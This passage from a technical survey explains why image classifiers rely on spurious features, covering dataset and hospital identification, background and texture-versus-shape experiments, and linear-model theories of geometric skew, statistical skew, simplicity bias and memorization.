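In their most direct test, they gave 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 × 100 pixels, to three networks trained to identify the datasets. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, which has many images of about that size. When the textures were 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks chose CC most often, for 493 to 571 of them. Since the textures had no subject matter, the size must have influenced the answer.

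In another test, they shrank all the real images to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224 × 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of that loss may come from missing detail. They also shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these differences were 88–89% accurate, slightly more than networks trained on the original images.

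Saleknia and Sabokrou then compared the datasets' subject matter without training on the dataset names. They used DINOv2, a network trained without human labels, to produce a numerical description of each image, and sorted the descriptions into three clusters. Even when clusters were matched to datasets as favourably as possible, only 46.95% of images fell in the cluster matched to their own dataset. The same procedure recovered the object categories of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images, with 81.8% accuracy. They conclude that the three web collections differ much less in content than the game suggests.

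Resizing traces clearly matter, but this evidence doesn't rule out a large role for content. Subtracting a blurred copy of an image from the original leaves the outlines of objects, and outlines alone gave 73.2% accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Clustering finds the broadest divisions among images, such as people versus products, whereas a trained network can combine many small differences. The captions are better evidence of content's role because a sentence can't contain interpolation traces. Unless the captioning network described image quality as well as content, most of the 63.8% accuracy must come from what the images show. Liu and He also found that features learned by identifying datasets helped somewhat with recognizing objects. With those features fixed and only a final layer trained, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for random features.

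A high identification score means little by itself. Saleknia and Sabokrou used one network to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images, then trained a second to tell the originals from the enlarged copies. The second network was 95.4% accurate, although both sets showed the same things.

### Recognizing the hospital in a chest X-ray

In medicine, the source of an image can be a strong clue to the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied pneumonia classifiers using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, a classifier did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital system than on held-out images from its own.

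Zech and colleagues also trained networks to recognize which hospital system an image came from, and these were correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, so a classifier trained on both could greatly improve its score by recognizing the hospital. Relying on the hospital in this way could explain a drop in performance at an outside hospital, but so could unfamiliar equipment or patients.

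Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested whether careful preparation of X-rays removes the traces that identify the hospital. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and gave them all the same file format, compression and size. No patient appeared in both training and test images. They also cropped each image to a box around the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where radiographers' markers usually are. A standard ResNet-50 network still identified the collection with an F1 score of 99.3%. (The F1 score combines the share of a collection's images that the network finds with the share of its identifications that are right.) With only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels visible, the score was 99.0%.

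A classifier given only outlines of the organs identified the source dataset with 88.6% accuracy. Dack and Dai find this surprising, because people would struggle with the task. To explain a similar result with organ maps, they suggest that the shapes may carry information about the patients' demographics. But another network drew the outlines, and it may draw them differently on images of different quality. Saleknia and Sabokrou's objection may also apply here. The Spanish collection, PadChest, started with smaller images than the others and was on average the easiest to identify.

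Hospitals evidently remain distinguishable after the obvious markers are cropped out, but this does not establish whether a diagnostic classifier uses the remaining differences. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined that question in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early training sets for detecting COVID-19 took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so a classifier could separate them by recognizing the source instead of the disease. Classifiers trained this way looked accurate on held-out images but did much worse on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced the classifiers' answers, and also used a generative network to alter X-rays so that they looked positive or negative. The influential features included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body,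 which have nothing to do with the disease. These findings are much closer to evidence of reliance than a hospital-identification score is, because they come from classifiers trained for the medical task.

### Changing the background

Everyday photographs allow more controlled edits. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet pictures from nine broad categories, such as dogs, fish and musical instruments. Classifiers did clearly better than guessing on test images that kept only the background. Other test images showed an object pasted onto a new background.

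Pasting an object onto a new background can leave odd edges or lighting that confuse a classifier. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of pasted image, one with a background from another picture of the same category and one with a background from a random category. Both involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's category. When they chose the most misleading background for each object, classifiers failed on up to 87.5% of the objects they could otherwise recognize, though such pairings may be very rare in practice. They also found that more accurate classifiers tended to depend less on backgrounds.

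Unfamiliarity could explain some of these errors, as with the cow pasted onto sand, so pictures without the object are a better test. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) used such pictures to look for harmful spurious features across ImageNet. For each class, they broke the network's internal features into components and inspected the images that activated each component most strongly. If these images shared something other than the object, it was a candidate for a harmful feature.

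Neuhaus and colleagues then checked the candidate features on images that contained the feature but not the object. For example, a picture of a bird feeder with no bird could make a classifier predict "hummingbird". They collected such images into a test set for other ImageNet classifiers. Because they searched for features that cause errors, the test set shows that classifiers rely on these features, but not what share of ordinary errors this reliance causes.

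### Shape against texture

A spurious feature can also belong to the object itself. An elephant's wrinkled skin helps identify it in a photograph but may be missing from a drawing. If a classifier depends on the skin, it may fail on drawings even when the outline is clear.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters across the whole image. The test used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the visual texture of another, to create images such as a bear with the surface of a clock. There are 1,280 of these images, made from 160 sources of shape and 48 of texture. Only answers that match one of the two sources count:

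$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

"Bias" here means a preference, which need not be harmful. People have a shape bias of about 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 has one of 0.21, so about four in five of the model's counted answers follow the texture. The result became a popular explanation for why classifiers fail on drawings and other new styles.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with the test. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. The supposed texture can also include colours and recognizable parts of objects. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on icons with silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

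Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't recognize the textures. Agreement among participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The researchers also object to the ratio because it is the same for a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

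The size of the measured texture preference also depends heavily on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet class, CNNs matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, so most answers matched neither. With the usual restricted list, the same networks matched the shape on 20% of the same images and the texture on 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape matches make up 16% of all shape and texture matches without the restriction and 40% with it.

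### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used a simpler method than cue conflict. They weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt large-scale shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the contours of smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

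The researchers tested 20 people and the networks on the same images, 50 from each of 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
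| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture.

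However, the 6 × 6 shuffle was a stronger manipulation than the smoothing filter. In the study's own measurements, with nearly the same settings, the shuffle left only 18% of the shape score intact, while the filter left 52% of the texture score. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The comparison between 27.6% and 79.5% therefore exaggerates the advantage of shape over texture by an unknown amount. The comparison between networks is more reliable because each network was tested on the same altered images.

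The contrast between the two versions of ResNet-50 may be the most useful result for bias-fitting. They have the same architecture, but the one with modern training retained more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends partly on its training. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the shuffle, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with such changes. CLIP's results are harder to interpret because it was trained on many more images and also on text.

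The cue that classifiers prefer also depends on the subject of the images. Removing colour usually did much more harm in medical images than in everyday photographs. Classifiers of satellite images suffered most from the loss of texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. Texture may be a core feature in satellite images, whereas it is often spurious in a shift from photographs to drawings.

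### Do these preferences predict failure?

If reliance on texture causes failures under domain shift, classifiers that prefer shape should generalize better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* using 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because a better architecture might raise both shape preference and accuracy without one causing the other.

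The tests used ordinary ImageNet-style photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult ones, drawings and other changes of style, and adversarial images, which contain small alterations designed to cause errors. Shape preference had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training (training on such altered images), it was moderately associated with better recognition of drawings and other styles, but not with accuracy on the other tests. Adversarially trained networks did best on changed styles and adversarial images when they balanced shape and texture, with a score of about 0.5.

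Gavrikov and Keuper found no single preference that predicted generalization across all four kinds of test. Accuracy on images reduced to fine detail came closest. Although people can barely recognize these images, networks' accuracy on them correlated positively with performance on every kind of test except adversarial images. The benefit levelled off quickly, and even the best network recognized only 9% of the fine-detail images on average. Gavrikov and Keuper worry that the test sets may share regularities with the training data, which would raise the scores of networks that use them.

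More training data did not necessarily change the preference for shape either. A ResNet-50 also trained on the 100 million YFCC images generally performed better than the ordinary one but had the same shape preference, 0.21. At least some of the improvement from wider coverage must therefore have come from something other than a shift towards shape.

These correlations show that a score on the conflict test is a poor substitute for testing a classifier on the target domain. They don't show that texture is harmless, because they are correlations across training methods, and each method changes many things at once.

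Methods designed to reduce texture reliance face a similar problem. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained networks with several such methods and tested them on stylized pictures, sketches, edges and silhouettes. Accuracy on these images varied a lot between training runs, and even between stages of the same run. A researcher who reports one run, or picks the stage with the best test score, can easily mistake chance variation for improvement. Using repeated runs and statistical tests, Kalischek and colleagues found that some published methods brought no significant improvement. Methods that altered the training images did better than those that altered features inside the network.

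### When the background helps

A feature that changes between domains can still be informative in each of them. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, argue that discarding it can waste useful evidence. (This Li is not the one who studied generative classifiers.) Let c be the content of the picture, such as the animal's shape, b the background, and y = 1 the label "cow". If shape and background are independent once the animal is known, their evidence combines as follows:

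$$\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid c,b)=\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid c)+\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1\mid b)-\operatorname{logit}p(y{=}1)$$

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds. Suppose cows and camels are equally common and a blurry shape makes "cow" 60% likely. If 90% of the animals on grass in this domain are cows, a grassy background raises the probability to 93%. In a domain where only 10% of the animals on grass are cows, the same picture has a 14% probability of showing a cow. A classifier that kept the old relation would still assign it 93%.

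The background matters much less when the animal is clear. If the shape alone makes "cow" 99.9% likely, "cow" is still about 99% likely in the domain where cows are rare on grass. An ideal classifier would use the background mainly for ambiguous pictures. The failures in the background experiments suggest that real classifiers often give the background too much weight.

Li and colleagues prove that the background can improve prediction whenever it carries information about the label that the content lacks. To use that information, a classifier needs the relation between background and label that holds in the target domain, which it can't just copy from its training data. Their method therefore separates content from background and uses the content to assign provisional labels to unlabelled images from the target domain. It then relearns the relation from these images, correcting for the expected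 errors in the provisional labels.

On PACS, this method averaged 83.4%, against 78.0% for ERM and 81.5% for the best competing method. Its lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points on OfficeHome and 0.2 on DomainNet, a larger collection of pictures in six styles. Unlike ERM, the method adapts to images from the target domain, which may explain part of its advantage over ERM. Stable Feature Boosting, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also relearns the background relation from unlabelled target images. The new method beat it by 2.2 points on PACS, 2.4 on OfficeHome and 1.3 on DomainNet.

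The argument depends on separating content from background, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for doing so are hard to verify in real data. It also depends on the content predictions being accurate enough to correct how the classifier uses the background. If a classifier has barely learned the shape of a cow, its provisional labels will be close to random, so it can't use them to relearn which classes grass predicts in the new domain.

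## Why training relies on a spurious feature when the object itself suffices

The background is useful evidence when the animal is unclear, but in most photographs of cows the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. A classifier that used only shape could label every training image correctly, so ERM could bring the loss close to zero without using the grass. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers use the grass anyway.

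The explanation depends on two groups of training images: a majority whose backgrounds match their labels (cows on grass, camels on sand) and a minority whose backgrounds don't.

### A task that should be easy

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to rule out the more obvious reasons for failure, so they studied only tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core feature predicts the label perfectly in every domain.
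- The core feature has the same distribution in every domain.
- Among images with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. A camel on grass looks like any other camel.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, such as green and yellow ground.
- The classifier receives the two features separately and does not have to disentangle them.

Without the first condition, reliance on the spurious feature would not be puzzling. In the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, noise makes the core quantity less predictive, so the spurious one adds information. The second condition matters for the dispute about missing data because it rules out new views of the animal itself. If the training set has some cows on sand and some camels on grass, and the test set uses the same two backgrounds, only the proportions of each animal on each background change.

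The theory covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

$$h(x)=w_{\mathrm{core}}\cdot x_{\mathrm{core}}+w_{\mathrm{sp}}\,x_{\mathrm{sp}}+b$$

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier predicts "cow" for an image x if h(x) is positive. The margin of the image is y·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Among correct predictions, the margin is larger the further h(x) is from zero.

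Many linear classifiers can label every training image correctly in such a task. Engineers usually train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the usual losses and unlimited time, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all those that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

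In the simplest task, the shape feature equals y for every image. The background feature equals y for a share p of the images and −y for the rest. Only four kinds of image exist, as in the cow and camel example, and the weights have to satisfy two requirements:

$$w_{\mathrm{core}}+w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ge 1\ \text{(majority)},\qquad w_{\mathrm{core}}-w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ge 1\ \text{(minority)}$$

Any weight on the background makes one of these requirements harder to meet, so the smallest solution is a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 0. This holds for any p below 1, because one cow on sand imposes the same requirement as a thousand. If there are no minority images, the second requirement disappears, and the smallest solution gives shape and background a weight of ½ each.

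So the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background even with 99% of the images in the majority group, but it does use the background when the images are real. Nagarajan and colleagues replaced the shape feature with handwritten digits, using 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They mapped each digit to 50,000 random features, which made the classes linearly separable, and added a background feature with two possible values. The more strongly the background correlated with the class in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did on a test set with the correlation reversed.

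### Geometric skew

In the four-point task all cows have the same shape, but real cows vary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to classify images by their core features alone grows with the number of training images, both for digits and for small photographs from CIFAR-10. They do not prove that this must happen, but they suspect it happens because larger samples include rarer and harder images.

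The minority group is small, so fitting it by shape takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole training set by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Suppose the norms are 4 for the minority and 100 for the whole set. A classifier can then meet the margin requirement in two ways:

1. It can use shape for every image, at a norm of 100.
2. It can give the background a weight of 1, which provides every majority image with its full margin. This also takes 1 away from every minority image, so shape has to supply a margin of 2 for those, at a norm of 8. The total norm is √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1.

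The second option requires that the shape weights for the minority not worsen classification of the majority. In the digit and CIFAR-10 data, this extra requirement hardly changed the norm.

The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest possible norm, so it has to use the background. Let w_min and w_all be the smallest shape-only weights that fit the minority and the whole set. For background values of +1 and −1, and leaving out some small correction terms, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

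$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\mathrm{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\mathrm{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1$$

In the example, the ratio of the norms is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so the background weight is at least 0.6. If a cow on grass has a margin of 1, the grass contributes at least 0.6 of it. At a weight of 0.6, the background contributes −0.6 on sand, so the margin drops by 1.2 to −0.2 and the classifier labels the cow a camel. A cow whose margin on grass is above 1.2 would still be classified correctly at that weight.

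This lower bound is conservative. If the background weight is w, shape must supply a margin of at least 1 − w on every image, which requires a norm of at least 100(1 − w). The classifier's total norm cannot exceed 8.1, because a solution with that norm exists. So w is at least 0.92, and changing the background removes at least 1.84 from the margin.

The upper bound on the background weight is useful when the groups are about equally hard to fit. It is 0.11 at a ratio of 0.9, but 24 at a ratio of 0.04, which is too loose to be useful.

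How small the minority has to be depends on how quickly the norm grows with the number of images. If it grew with the square root of that number, a ratio of 0.04 between the minority's norm and the majority's would mean one minority image in 625. The sharper form of the argument only requires the minority's norm to be less than about half the majority's. Under the same assumption, that would be true of minorities of up to a fifth of the training set.

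Geometric skew may also explain why discarding images helped in Idrissi and colleagues' balancing experiments. Removing majority images lowers the norm needed to fit the whole set by shape, but not the norm needed to fit the minority.

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks, where the margin has no clear equivalent. They measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance also grew with the number of training images when the learning rate was fixed, but levelled off when the rate decayed. In another test, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs. Half the images in each class had the line pattern assigned to that class, and the rest had one of the other nine. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10% when the line patterns no longer correlated with the classes.

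A linear classifier for health records gave a starker result. Its training set had 581 people whose use of public transport matched their obesity label and 10 whose use did not. On new people, its accuracy was 99.5% for the first group and 57.2% for the second. However, ten examples are very few, so missing data could reasonably explain the low accuracy on the second group.

### Statistical skew

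The four-point task has no geometric skew, but when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on it by gradient descent, the background still had a substantial share of the weight after long training. Training approaches the maximum-margin classifier only in the limit, and does so extremely slowly.

With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), every image has the same loss when all weights start at zero, so every image has the same influence on the first step. Each majority image pushes the background weight up, and each minority image pushes it down by the same amount. The net push is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, compared with 1 for shape. For p = 0.95 the net push is 0.9, so the first step increases the background weight almost as much as the shape weight.

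Once the background has some weight, majority images have larger margins and smaller losses, so each has less influence than a minority image. This should correct the initial mistake. But the losses of both groups are shrinking, and the corrections shrink with them. If the steps are infinitely small and t is the total training time, the weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{core}}=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)+\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

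$$w_{\mathrm{sp}}=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)-\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

For p = 0.95 this gives:

| Training time t | Shape weight | Background weight | Background ÷ shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The background weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47, and never falls. Its relative importance declines only because the shape weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic, so extending training from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only about halves the ratio of background weight to shape weight.

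Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for every task that meets the five conditions and has no geometric skew. The background's contribution relative to shape shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that is zero at p = 0.5 and increases with p.

In the four-point task, this reliance causes no errors. At t = 1,000, a cow on sand has a margin of 6.08 − 1.47 = 4.61. The classifier would misclassify it only if the sand signal were more than about four times as strong as in training, or the shape signal less than about a quarter as strong. Statistical skew therefore makes a classifier vulnerable to changes like these, while a large geometric skew can cause errors when only the background changes.

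### Copying images without adding new ones

Copying an image gives it more weight in the average loss but does not change which classifiers fit the training set. Copying can therefore create a statistical skew without a geometric one. Nagarajan and colleagues used this method to test the effect of correlation alone.

One experiment trained a fully connected network on each of two sets of handwritten digits. The control set contained two versions of each of 30,000 digits, one with a background that agreed with the label and one with a background that disagreed, so background and label were unrelated. The second set contained the same 60,000 images plus copies of those whose background agreed with the label, for a total of 330,000 images, with ten agreeing images for every disagreeing one. The tests varied the strength of the background and made it agree with the label on all images or on none.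 The network trained on the set with the copies was more vulnerable to these changes.

They repeated the experiment with a ResNet and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each photograph appeared in ten versions, one for every line pattern, which made 50,000 control images. Copying the versions whose pattern matched the label brought the total to 455,000. (The study gives the ratio as 10:1, but its counts make it about 9:1.) The copies again increased reliance on the spurious feature.

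Both sets contain the same distinct pictures, and every object appears with every background. Adding copies left no combination with fewer examples, so any shortage of minority images is only relative to the copies. By the measures of Ye and colleagues, the digit set with copies has a correlation shift of 0.41 against a test set in which background and label are unrelated, while the control set has none. Both have a diversity shift of 0.

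The digit set with copies is 5.5 times the size of the control set, so a network trained for the same number of epochs on each makes more updates on the larger one. The extra updates are unlikely to explain the result, because in the linear theory longer training makes the background less important, although a neural network may behave differently.

The added backgrounds and lines are artificial, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure on natural photographs comes from statistical skew. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not completely robust, even though the set had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect additional causes specific to neural networks.

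### Simple features crowd out complex ones

In the five-condition tasks, a linear classifier can use shape as easily as background, but in photographs the background is often much easier to use. A classifier may need only average colour to recognize a lawn, but it has to recognize cows in many poses.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied what networks do when features differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, while what they call a 5-slab feature, in which the two labels alternate in five bands along a line, needs four.

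In one experiment, each example had one simple feature and 49 complex (5-slab) features, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature among the test examples to remove its relation to the label, and the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was absent.

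The image version stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck. All four standard networks tested relied entirely on the digit, yet one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In a further experiment, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while each complex feature was fully predictive. The networks still used only the simple one and got about 95% of the test examples right. Simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions, thus lowered accuracy even without domain shift. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and none changed the outcome.

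This explanation differs from geometric skew, which can arise when both features are equally simple. It also depends on the assumption that spurious features in real images tend to be simpler. That is plausible for lawns and corner markers, but Shah and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial images because researchers had no general definition of a feature.

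Simplicity bias also depends on the design of the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its total input. The usual rule, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On collages of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a ReLU network relied on the digits, and when only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. With an activation function optimized for the photographs, the network relied on them much more.

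The training collages were the same in both cases, so they must have contained usable information about the photographs. But Teney and colleagues found the new activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and these images indicated which feature to use. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digits. The networks were small and fully connected, and on ordinary image classification the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU.

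### Why larger models can make it worse

A model is overparameterized if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether overparameterization encourages reliance on spurious features. They trained models of different sizes using reweighting, a standard remedy that multiplies each image's loss by a factor that gives all groups equal total weight.

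With reweighting, the smallest network on CelebA misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks fitted every training image but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, despite a lower average error. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted every training image. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. ERM can therefore fail without overparameterization, but overparameterization can cancel the benefit of reweighting.

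Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of training examples that a model has to memorize. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, of which 300 were in the minority group. A classifier that followed the spurious feature would be right on nearly all the others and would have to memorize only those 300. The core features were so noisy that even the best classifier based on them would misjudge about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480, so using the spurious feature required less memorization. If the groups were equal in size, a classifier that used the spurious feature would have to memorize 1,500 examples, compared with 480 for one that used the core features. In the simulation, larger models did have lower worst-group error once the groups were equal.

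Under certain conditions, a linear maximum-margin classifier provably uses the spurious feature and gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. This happens because memorizing an image adds to the norm of the weights, and the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm. The conditions are extreme, with at most one minority image in 2,001.

This argument resembles geometric skew, since in both cases the classifier keeps its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority. But Sagawa and colleagues' argument requires a noisy core feature, which the first of the five conditions rules out. When the core feature is noisy, relying on a spurious one can be the right choice for the training domain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that reducing reliance on the spurious feature can increase error on new data from the same distribution.

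The memorization account also explains why reweighting and discarding images affect large models differently. If a linear model can fit every training image, the maximum-margin solution is the same however the images are weighted in the loss. Removing majority images changes the solution, because a model that used the core feature would then have fewer of them to memorize. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model.

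### Is the loss function to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that classifiers rely on a spurious feature because of the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing margins that are already large. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with this loss approaches the maximum-margin solution. Puli and colleagues consider that solution unsuitable when one feature determines the label.

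The paper's main example has a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, so a small weight on it produces a large margin. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy. On test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label, but only about 30% of those where it disagreed.

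The model used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise to memorize the minority. Weights formed by summing the minority examples' noise patterns raise those examples' margins in proportion to d, the number of noise features. Their effect on any other example is random and grows only as √d. With enough noise features, the model can therefore memorize the minority without disrupting its predictions on the other examples.

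Puli and colleagues prove that if the minority is small enough, and the spurious feature and the number of noise features are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one. Its accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. The result can hold without overparameterization, as in their experiment, where the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

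This goes further than the result on geometric skew, where Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is positive. Puli and colleagues give an example of a classifier that has a positive spurious weight and still reaches 100% test accuracy. They also argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. This criticism applies to the theorem of Shah and colleagues, which covers only a fixed number of training steps, but less well to their experiments, in which networks still ignored fully predictive features at the end of training.

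As an alternative, Puli and colleagues recommend four losses that encourage equal margins on all images. A classifier that relies on the background has larger margins on majority images than on minority images, so equalizing the margins counteracts that reliance. In their linear example, if there are fewer features than training examples, any classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the core feature. They designed three of the losses. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the fourth, spectral decoupling, in 2021 for different reasons. It is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the square of the classifier's output.

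Puli and colleagues tested all four losses on real images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with standard training to 75.9–80.5% with the four losses on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA. The training images stayed the same, so the gains are evidence against a simple lack of data as the cause of failure. The size of the gains is less certain because each result averages only two runs, and the spread for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points. Worst-group accuracy with standard training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points across learning rates and levels of weight decay. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues reported 85.5% with standard training, which is higher than Puli and colleagues' result for any of the four losses.

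The paper's title overstates the loss function's role in the failure. In the linear example, the loss favours the spurious feature only because that feature is strongly correlated with the label in the training data. If the two agreed half the time, the feature would offer no advantage. The shift also causes much of the drop in accuracy. On new data with the correlation unchanged, the model's accuracy would be about 84% (90% on nine tenths of the examples and 30% on the rest). That is worse than the 100% available from the core feature, but far better than the result below 40% after the shift. The work does show that a perfect core feature and plenty of training examples are not enough to make standard training use that feature.

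### How far the proofs reach

The theorems on geometric skew, statistical skew, memorization and equal margins concern linear classifiers. A neural network learns its own features, so it has no single shape weight or background weight that the formulas could describe. The network experiments are consistent with the theorems, but they do not establish that the same mechanism operates in networks.

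Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features. After a few steps, the network relies almost entirely on the simple feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a proof that, early in training, a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. That proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as linear in its parameters.

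*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that, in its model, gradient descent on the full training set favours shortcuts, while stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch for each step, favours core features. This is hard to reconcile with practice, since engineers normally train image classifiers on small batches and those classifiers still rely on spurious features. Random batches may reduce this reliance without removing it.

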